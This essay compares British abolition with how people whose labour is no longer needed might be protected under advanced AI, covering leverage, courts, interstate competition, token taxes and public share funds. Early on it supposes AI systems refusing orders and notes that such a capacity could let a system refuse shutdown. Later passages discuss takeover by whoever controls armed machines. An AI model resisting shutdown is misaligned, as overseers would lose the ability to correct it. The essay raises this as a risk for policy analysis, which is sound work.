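British abolition may be a closer precedent for AI systems than for superfluous people. The enslaved did valuable work for owners who could buy and sell them, and under advanced AI, machines would be in that position. Whether machines could suffer is an open question, but if enough people came to believe they could, reformers might campaign for them as Wilberforce did for the enslaved. Wiblin thinks AI systems may eventually win legal personhood and the right to own property. Their share of the world's wealth could then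 keep growing, since they might earn higher returns than people.

AI systems might also defend people. They would have the leverage that human workers had lost, because the powerful would depend on their work. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and an AI system in charge of a police force could refuse too, if its makers had designed it that way. Alexander doubts that makers would do this, because companies and governments always have an interest in AI that obeys them. He also sees a respectable reason to demand obedience, because nobody can be sure that an AI system's moral judgement is sound. The ability to refuse cruel orders could also let a system refuse to shut down.

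## Conditions for a similar outcome under advanced AI

Under advanced AI, people whose labour nobody needed would have little or no leverage of their own, so L would be close to zero in the protection condition, m·B + L + K > C. Powerful people would protect the public only if their own concern (m·B) and pressure from the public's defenders (K) together outweighed the cost (C). Strong concern can make up for weak pressure, or the reverse, as in 1807, when ministers acted under little visible pressure.

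The formula also leaves out much of what decided the outcome in Britain. It treats the powerful as one actor, although planters and taxpayers had different interests. It assumes that everyone knows what the group is suffering. It describes a single decision, but protection has to survive every later government. And the cost, C, includes whatever a rival state could gain at a generous state's expense. A similar outcome under advanced AI would therefore be likely only if most of these conditions held:

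1. Some powerful people value others' welfare for its own sake.
2. The public's defenders have power that doesn't rest on labour.
3. People can see abuse and publicise it.
4. Supporters of protection can outvote or compensate those who lose by it.
5. Someone enforces protection after public attention fades.
6. Rivals do not punish the state that protects.
7. The public secures commitments while it still has leverage.

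A kind and secure ruler could protect people without most of these, but their safety would then depend on that ruler's successors.

### Concern that costs something

Some members of Parliament voted to end slavery out of conscience, but most of them had little to lose by it. Under advanced AI, the concern of the owners and officials who had to give something up would matter most.

What people say about helping others is weak evidence of what they would do, and an irreversible gift would be much better evidence. Anthropic's founders can still revoke their pledge to give away 80% of their wealth, so moving the shares to independent foundations soon after the company's stock listing would be stronger evidence than the pledge. How rich countries treat people who have almost no leverage over them, such as refugees and the very poor abroad, is also evidence. If spending on these people falls as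 a country gets richer, its citizens should not expect much protection from concern alone.

### Power that does not come from work

In 1772, fifteen years before the abolition committee existed, a court helped an enslaved man named James Somerset. He had escaped in London, and in 1771 his owner had him seized and put in irons on a ship bound for Jamaica. Granville Sharp helped with his case, and the chief justice, Lord Mansfield, ruled that English law gave the owner no power to remove him by force. The ruling made a slave owner give way to a man with no vote and no money, though it did not free anyone in the colonies. Later campaigners had votes and property as well as the courts.

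Court orders and election results restrain a government only if the people with weapons obey them. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that if somebody announces on the radio today that he is the new president, people can call soldiers they know to find out whether it is true. If a few administrators controlled an army of robots, there would be nobody to call. Votes and courts would therefore protect people under advanced AI only if no single office could redirect the armed machines.

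Duvenaud also expects governments to keep fully obedient AI for themselves and leave everyone else with versions that won't help organise serious opposition. This makes him keener on open models, which people can run on machines they own. He is very worried about biological weapons, and thinks governments will use that danger to justify excessive control.

Citizens can check some of these conditions early. They can ask who has authority to change the instructions given to police and military AI, and whether a second institution must agree. They can also test whether an ordinary AI assistant will help them plan a lawful protest against their own government.

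### Abuse that people can see

The abolitionists had to bring their evidence across an ocean, but it was easy to understand. James Williams described specific floggings and where they happened, and officials could go there and ask about them. Neglect under advanced AI might be much harder to describe. For example, if a basic income fell slightly behind prices every year, witnesses would have no atrocity to report.

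Good treatment may also be misleading evidence. Duvenaud compares people to a turkey that a farmer feeds every day. The turkey has more and more reason to think the farmer is on its side, until the farmer kills it.

Some researchers, including Jan Kulveit and Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, are trying to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index. They want precise questions that forecasters can answer about whether people are losing control, but this has proved difficult. A person who relies on AI for every decision might be unusually well informed or completely dependent, and the statistics would look much the same in either case. Even a simple measure, such as the share of income that goes to humans, could fail if hybrids of humans and AI successfully claimed to count as human.

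AI could also make abuse easier to find by searching millions of government records for patterns that no newspaper could afford to look for, but somebody outside the government would need access to those records. A reasonable early test of such access is whether journalists and courts can inspect automated decisions about policing and welfare today.

### Outvoting or paying the losers

Britain had to both outvote the slave owners and pay them. By 1833 the West India interest had only about twenty supporters left in the Commons, yet the owners still received £20 million. Under advanced AI, the owners of machines would be few and easy to outvote in an honest election, but they would hold most of the money, so nobody else could afford to buy them off.

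The public could still offer them other things, such as land, building permits, electricity or legal protection for their property. Suppose a company would earn £100 billion a year with the government's cooperation and £60 billion without it. It would do better to pay a levy of £30 billion than to lose that cooperation. If it could later earn the full £100 billion alone, it would have no reason to accept any levy.

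Few people in Britain owned slaves, yet the planters blocked emancipation through most of the 1820s, so a small interest group can still be powerful. The key indicator is whether legislatures can still pass laws that most voters want but the largest AI companies oppose.

### Enforcement after the public loses interest

In the Caribbean, the protections that lasted were mostly those that required little of others or that freed people could defend by refusing to work for bad employers. Economically superfluous people could not defend their protections this way, because employers would not need their work. They would need an enforcer with its own reasons to act, such as a court that heard individual claims or an agency with secure funding. A payment could also rise automatically with national output, so that nobody had to campaign for each increase.

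Automatic rules can be weakened by changing their definitions. Rob Wiblin pointed out to Duvenaud that if every human being received a fixed income, large families would impose a growing cost on everyone else, and the government would probably restrict births or eligibility. Duvenaud agreed. By redefining who qualified, a government could cut support without changing the headline rate. English officials did something similar in the 1870s, when they cut relief outside the workhouse without a new law. How a government treats its least noticed benefits now, particularly in years without an election, is some guide to how it would treat a larger promise later.

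### How the navy and treaties protected Britain

When Britain left the slave trade, competing planters in Cuba and Brazil took advantage. But Cuba and Brazil could not threaten Britain itself, and after the battle of Trafalgar in 1805, no enemy fleet seriously could. When Parliament banned the trade in 1807, Britain was at war with France, and its navy had already driven most French slave ships off the Atlantic. The United States banned imports of captives from January 1808. Portugal kept trading, but it depended on British protection. In November 1807, a British squadron escorted the Portuguese royal family to Brazil as they fled Napoleon's army.

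War also gave the navy a right to search neutral ships. After the war, a British court ruled in the 1817 case of the French ship *Le Louis* that the navy could not search foreign slave ships in peacetime without their governments' consent. Britain therefore had to bargain for permission. It had already promised Portugal £300,000 and the cancellation of a debt, and in an 1817 treaty it promised Spain £400,000. Treaties with Portugal, Spain and the Netherlands in 1817 and 1818 let each navy search the other's merchant ships, and sent captured slave ships before courts with judges from both countries.

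Slave traders evaded the treaties by sailing under the flags of countries that had not signed, but the treaties still made it more expensive for rivals to profit from Britain's withdrawal from the trade. Because its navy was dominant, Britain could lose 1.8% of its national income a year, by Kaufmann and Pape's estimate, without risking invasion. A state in a close arms race might not feel able to lose that much.

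### Can a generous state survive competition?

*Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by the political scientist Morgan MacInnes and colleagues, offers a theory of when states can treat their people well. As The Intelligence Curse explains the model, states can't freely choose their form of society, because it has to be competitive enough to survive among other states. A new technology that makes more pleasant societies possible can still leave people worse off if it also creates a harsh but very competitive alternative.

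The invented scores below show how. Suppose a society survives only if its competitiveness is within two points of the strongest form available.

| Form of society | Competitiveness | Citizens' welfare | Survives before AI? | Survives after AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrison state | 10 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Liberal democracy | 9 | 8 | Yes | No |
| Automated garrison state | 14 | 3 | Not yet possible | Yes |
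| Automated state with modest welfare | 12 | 5 | Not yet possible | Yes |
| Automated state with generous welfare | 9 | 12 | Not yet possible | No |

Before AI, the best society that could survive had a welfare score of 8. With AI, a score of 12 is technically possible, but the best society that can survive scores 5.

MacInnes and colleagues find examples in ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons from chariots, and power became concentrated in that elite. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power and wealth then became more evenly spread. Duvenaud takes a later example from Allan Dafoe, who worked with MacInnes. In the eighteenth century, Prussia began schooling ordinary people because armies with muskets needed them, although its elites disliked the idea. If competition helped ordinary people get schooling, it might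 also cause them to lose it.

MacInnes presented this work at a workshop in July 2025. Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, recorded its conclusion that apparently harmless technologies can reduce wellbeing under sufficiently strong competition, but couldn't tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes" or clearly wrong. The doubt is fair, because the model is persuasive about bronze and iron only since the winning armies are known, and nobody can yet measure how much a basic income would weaken a state that fought with machines.

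Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, replied at the same workshop. He used evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when successful ones multiply. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Patell argued that some stable outcomes preserve citizens' welfare under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete. Duvenaud's *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* calls this a direct rebuttal. But the two positions are compatible if MacInnes claims only that competition sometimes forces states to treat people badly. MacInnes and Patell disagree about how often it would do so.

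*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) describes a separate, simpler game that suggests why the number of rivals could matter. Two states with equal resources each decide how much to spend on arms. The rest becomes consumer goods, and the states divide all the goods in proportion to their arms. In equilibrium, each spends half its resources on arms and ends up with half of what it would have had if neither had armed. With ten states under the same rules, each would spend nine-tenths on arms and end up with a tenth of what it would have had if none had armed.

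If the states play the game every year, they can do better by agreeing not to arm, with any cheating to be met by a permanent arms race. With two states, the agreement holds if each cares about next year at least two-thirds as much as this year. With ten, each must care at least 91% as much, because a successful cheat can seize far more. The agreement also depends on the victims being able to rearm. If a sudden lead in AI let one state permanently disarm the other, having only two states would not make the agreement any safer than having ten.

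Military technology matters as well as numbers. *Survival of the Weakest* models conflict between inclusive and extractive societies, in which the extractive ones are more likely to win a direct contest. Inclusive societies can still last when there are strong outside powers and when military technology makes strong defensive forces important. The sea and the best navy defended Britain. It is still unclear whether autonomous weapons and cyberattacks will favour attackers or defenders.

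Competition between states has also protected people directly. According to *Interstate Competition and Political Stability*, rulers who might lose capital and workers to other countries must invest in public goods to keep them. In this model, competition partly replaces democracy. But it helps workers only while rulers want them to stay. Under advanced AI, governments might compete only for capital, and its owners could ask for lower taxes.

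The best early evidence would be a working agreement between the leading AI powers, with inspections that each side trusted. Rob Wiblin suggested to Duvenaud that countries might one day build an AI system that all of them could examine and then trust to enforce a treaty. It would do the job that judges from two countries did in the slave-trade courts, but with much more power. Duvenaud agrees that AI will make coordination easier, but he notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are separate companies because their founders failed to get along on this subject.

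### Acting while the public still has leverage

Duvenaud says that people now have a lot of influence over their institutions but are bad at coordinating, and that AI is likely to improve coordination while reducing human influence. By the time a good agreement becomes possible, ordinary people may no longer have enough influence to be included in it. The Intelligence Curse raises a similar concern and predicts that AI will replace workers before it provides much better ways of making agreements.

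British slave owners timed their settlement well, taking £20 million in compensation in 1833 while they still had allies in Parliament. The settlement gave freed people no land, and they had little chance of getting any once the abolition campaign had lost its momentum.

The public still has some leverage over AI companies. In November 2026, American voters voted against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

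This leverage doesn't depend on anyone's labour. Companies need land, water and electricity, and a town can refuse permission to build whether or not its residents have jobs. But the voters were trying to keep out a nuisance, and a company that loses in one town can try another. Towns or states could win a share of the profits only if many of them demanded similar terms before most of the building was finished, since a threat to refuse permission is much weaker afterwards.

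The public will probably have the most leverage before most people lose their jobs, and so before they feel much need to use it. Abolitionists faced a similar difficulty when they asked people who were not enslaved to sign petitions, but they could describe a cruelty that was already happening.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, are less worried about missing a deadline. They argue that democratically governed market economies are the best way to navigate the far future, and that pessimists underestimate the institutional forces that helped liberal societies overcome earlier predicted crises. If Goldstein and Salib are right, voters could correct a bad decision about AI decades later. But liberal societies overcame those crises while governments still needed their people's work. Acting early is also risky, because nobody yet knows which companies or activities will earn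 most of the money. Both problems favour measures that would spread power widely and that later voters could adjust without starting again.

### A tax on AI usage

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) argues that researchers should prioritize a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Companies already bill many customers by the token, and the tax would be a percentage of that bill.

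Companies might understate how many tokens they sold, so the proposal would have the cloud providers that run the models check the counts. They would first test the reported count without looking inside the model. If that failed, they would charge a standard rate based on average usage, and if that failed too, they would carry out a full audit with access to the model's workings. Each family of models would have its own rate, because different models and languages use different numbers of tokens for the same sentence.

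The country where people use the AI would collect the tax, even if the model ran abroad. This would help countries without leading AI companies. The tax would also be harder to avoid than a profits tax, which multinationals can reduce by moving their intellectual property to a low-tax country. Since it would fall on local use rather than development, a country that adopted it would lose less to its rivals.

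The tax would apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. A person who bought AI tutoring would pay it, but a bank that replaced its clerks with AI would not. The tax would therefore do little to slow the replacement of workers, and might leave much of the money made from it untaxed.

The tax would also raise little at first. If consumers in a country of 300 million people spent $300 billion a year on AI services, a 10% tax would bring in $100 per person. Paying everyone $10,000 at the same rate would require $30 trillion of such spending, close to the size of the American economy today. The rate could rise, but Irwin and colleagues designed the tax for a period when people are still the main consumers. If machines eventually bought and used most of what the economy produced, a tax on human consumption would leave most of that output untaxed.

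### Giving everyone a share of the capital

Another approach is to give people part of the income machines produce by making them owners. Duvenaud warns that this won't happen automatically. The English aristocracy had land, money and political connections before the Industrial Revolution, and still mostly failed to share in the new wealth. When he spoke, several leading AI companies were private, so ordinary people could not easily buy shares in them. Stock listings would help only people with savings to invest.

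A law could require large AI companies to issue new shares to a public fund. If the new shares made up 2% of each company's total every year for ten years, the fund would end up with about 18% of each company. The companies would pay no cash, and existing shareholders would bear the cost through smaller stakes. If the companies together paid shareholders $1 trillion a year, the fund could send about $600 a year to each of 300 million people. Payments would grow with the companies' profits, without a new vote each year.

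The shares would need voting rights to give the public some say over the companies as well as money. The law would also have to decide whether people could sell their shares. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state companies in 1992, many sold them cheaply, and a small number of people came to own much of Russian industry. A ban on selling would prevent that, but it would also keep people from using their shares to pay for urgent expenses such as surgery.

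Workshop Labs, a start-up connected with Drago and Laine, is trying to spread ownership in a different way. Duvenaud, who advises it, explained that a customer would upload personal data to secure storage and get an AI assistant trained on their knowledge and habits. The customer would pay for the computing and keep whatever the assistant earned. Wiblin doubted that a copy of one person could compete for long with the best general AI, and Duvenaud agreed that the data would eventually be worth almost nothing. The scheme might still give ordinary people something to sell for longer, though Duvenaud worried it could also speed up automation.

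### Could a later government take it back?

Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a token tax before they lose the incentive to do so. But a government that had lost that incentive could repeal the tax, or keep it and spend the money on something else. Duvenaud expects redistribution to shrink as people lose control of their governments.

Shares are not automatically safer. In 1983 Sweden's parliament created funds that used a tax on company profits to buy shares on behalf of workers. A centre-right coalition abolished the funds after winning the 1991 election. Alaska's constitution protects the capital of a fund built from the state's oil revenue, and since 1982 the state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from it. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, even though residents still had their votes and the fund. The state's supreme court later ruled that the payment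 depended on the annual budget.

Shares that people own personally would be harder to take away than a dividend that the state can decline to pay. They would be even harder to take away if they were legally identical to rich people's shares, because a court that let the government cancel them would put rich people's shares at risk too. The slave owners' compensation was similarly secure because part of it was in ordinary government stock, which Parliament could not have refused to honour without alarming the state's other lenders.

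But this protection works only while the rich also depend on the courts. A ruler with an automated army could confiscate the public's shares and assure his allies that theirs were safe. In his summary of the workshop, Duvenaud says the best plan anyone has is still basically to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". Spreading ownership early would give more people a reason to defend property rights, but those people would also need some control over the machines that enforced the rights.
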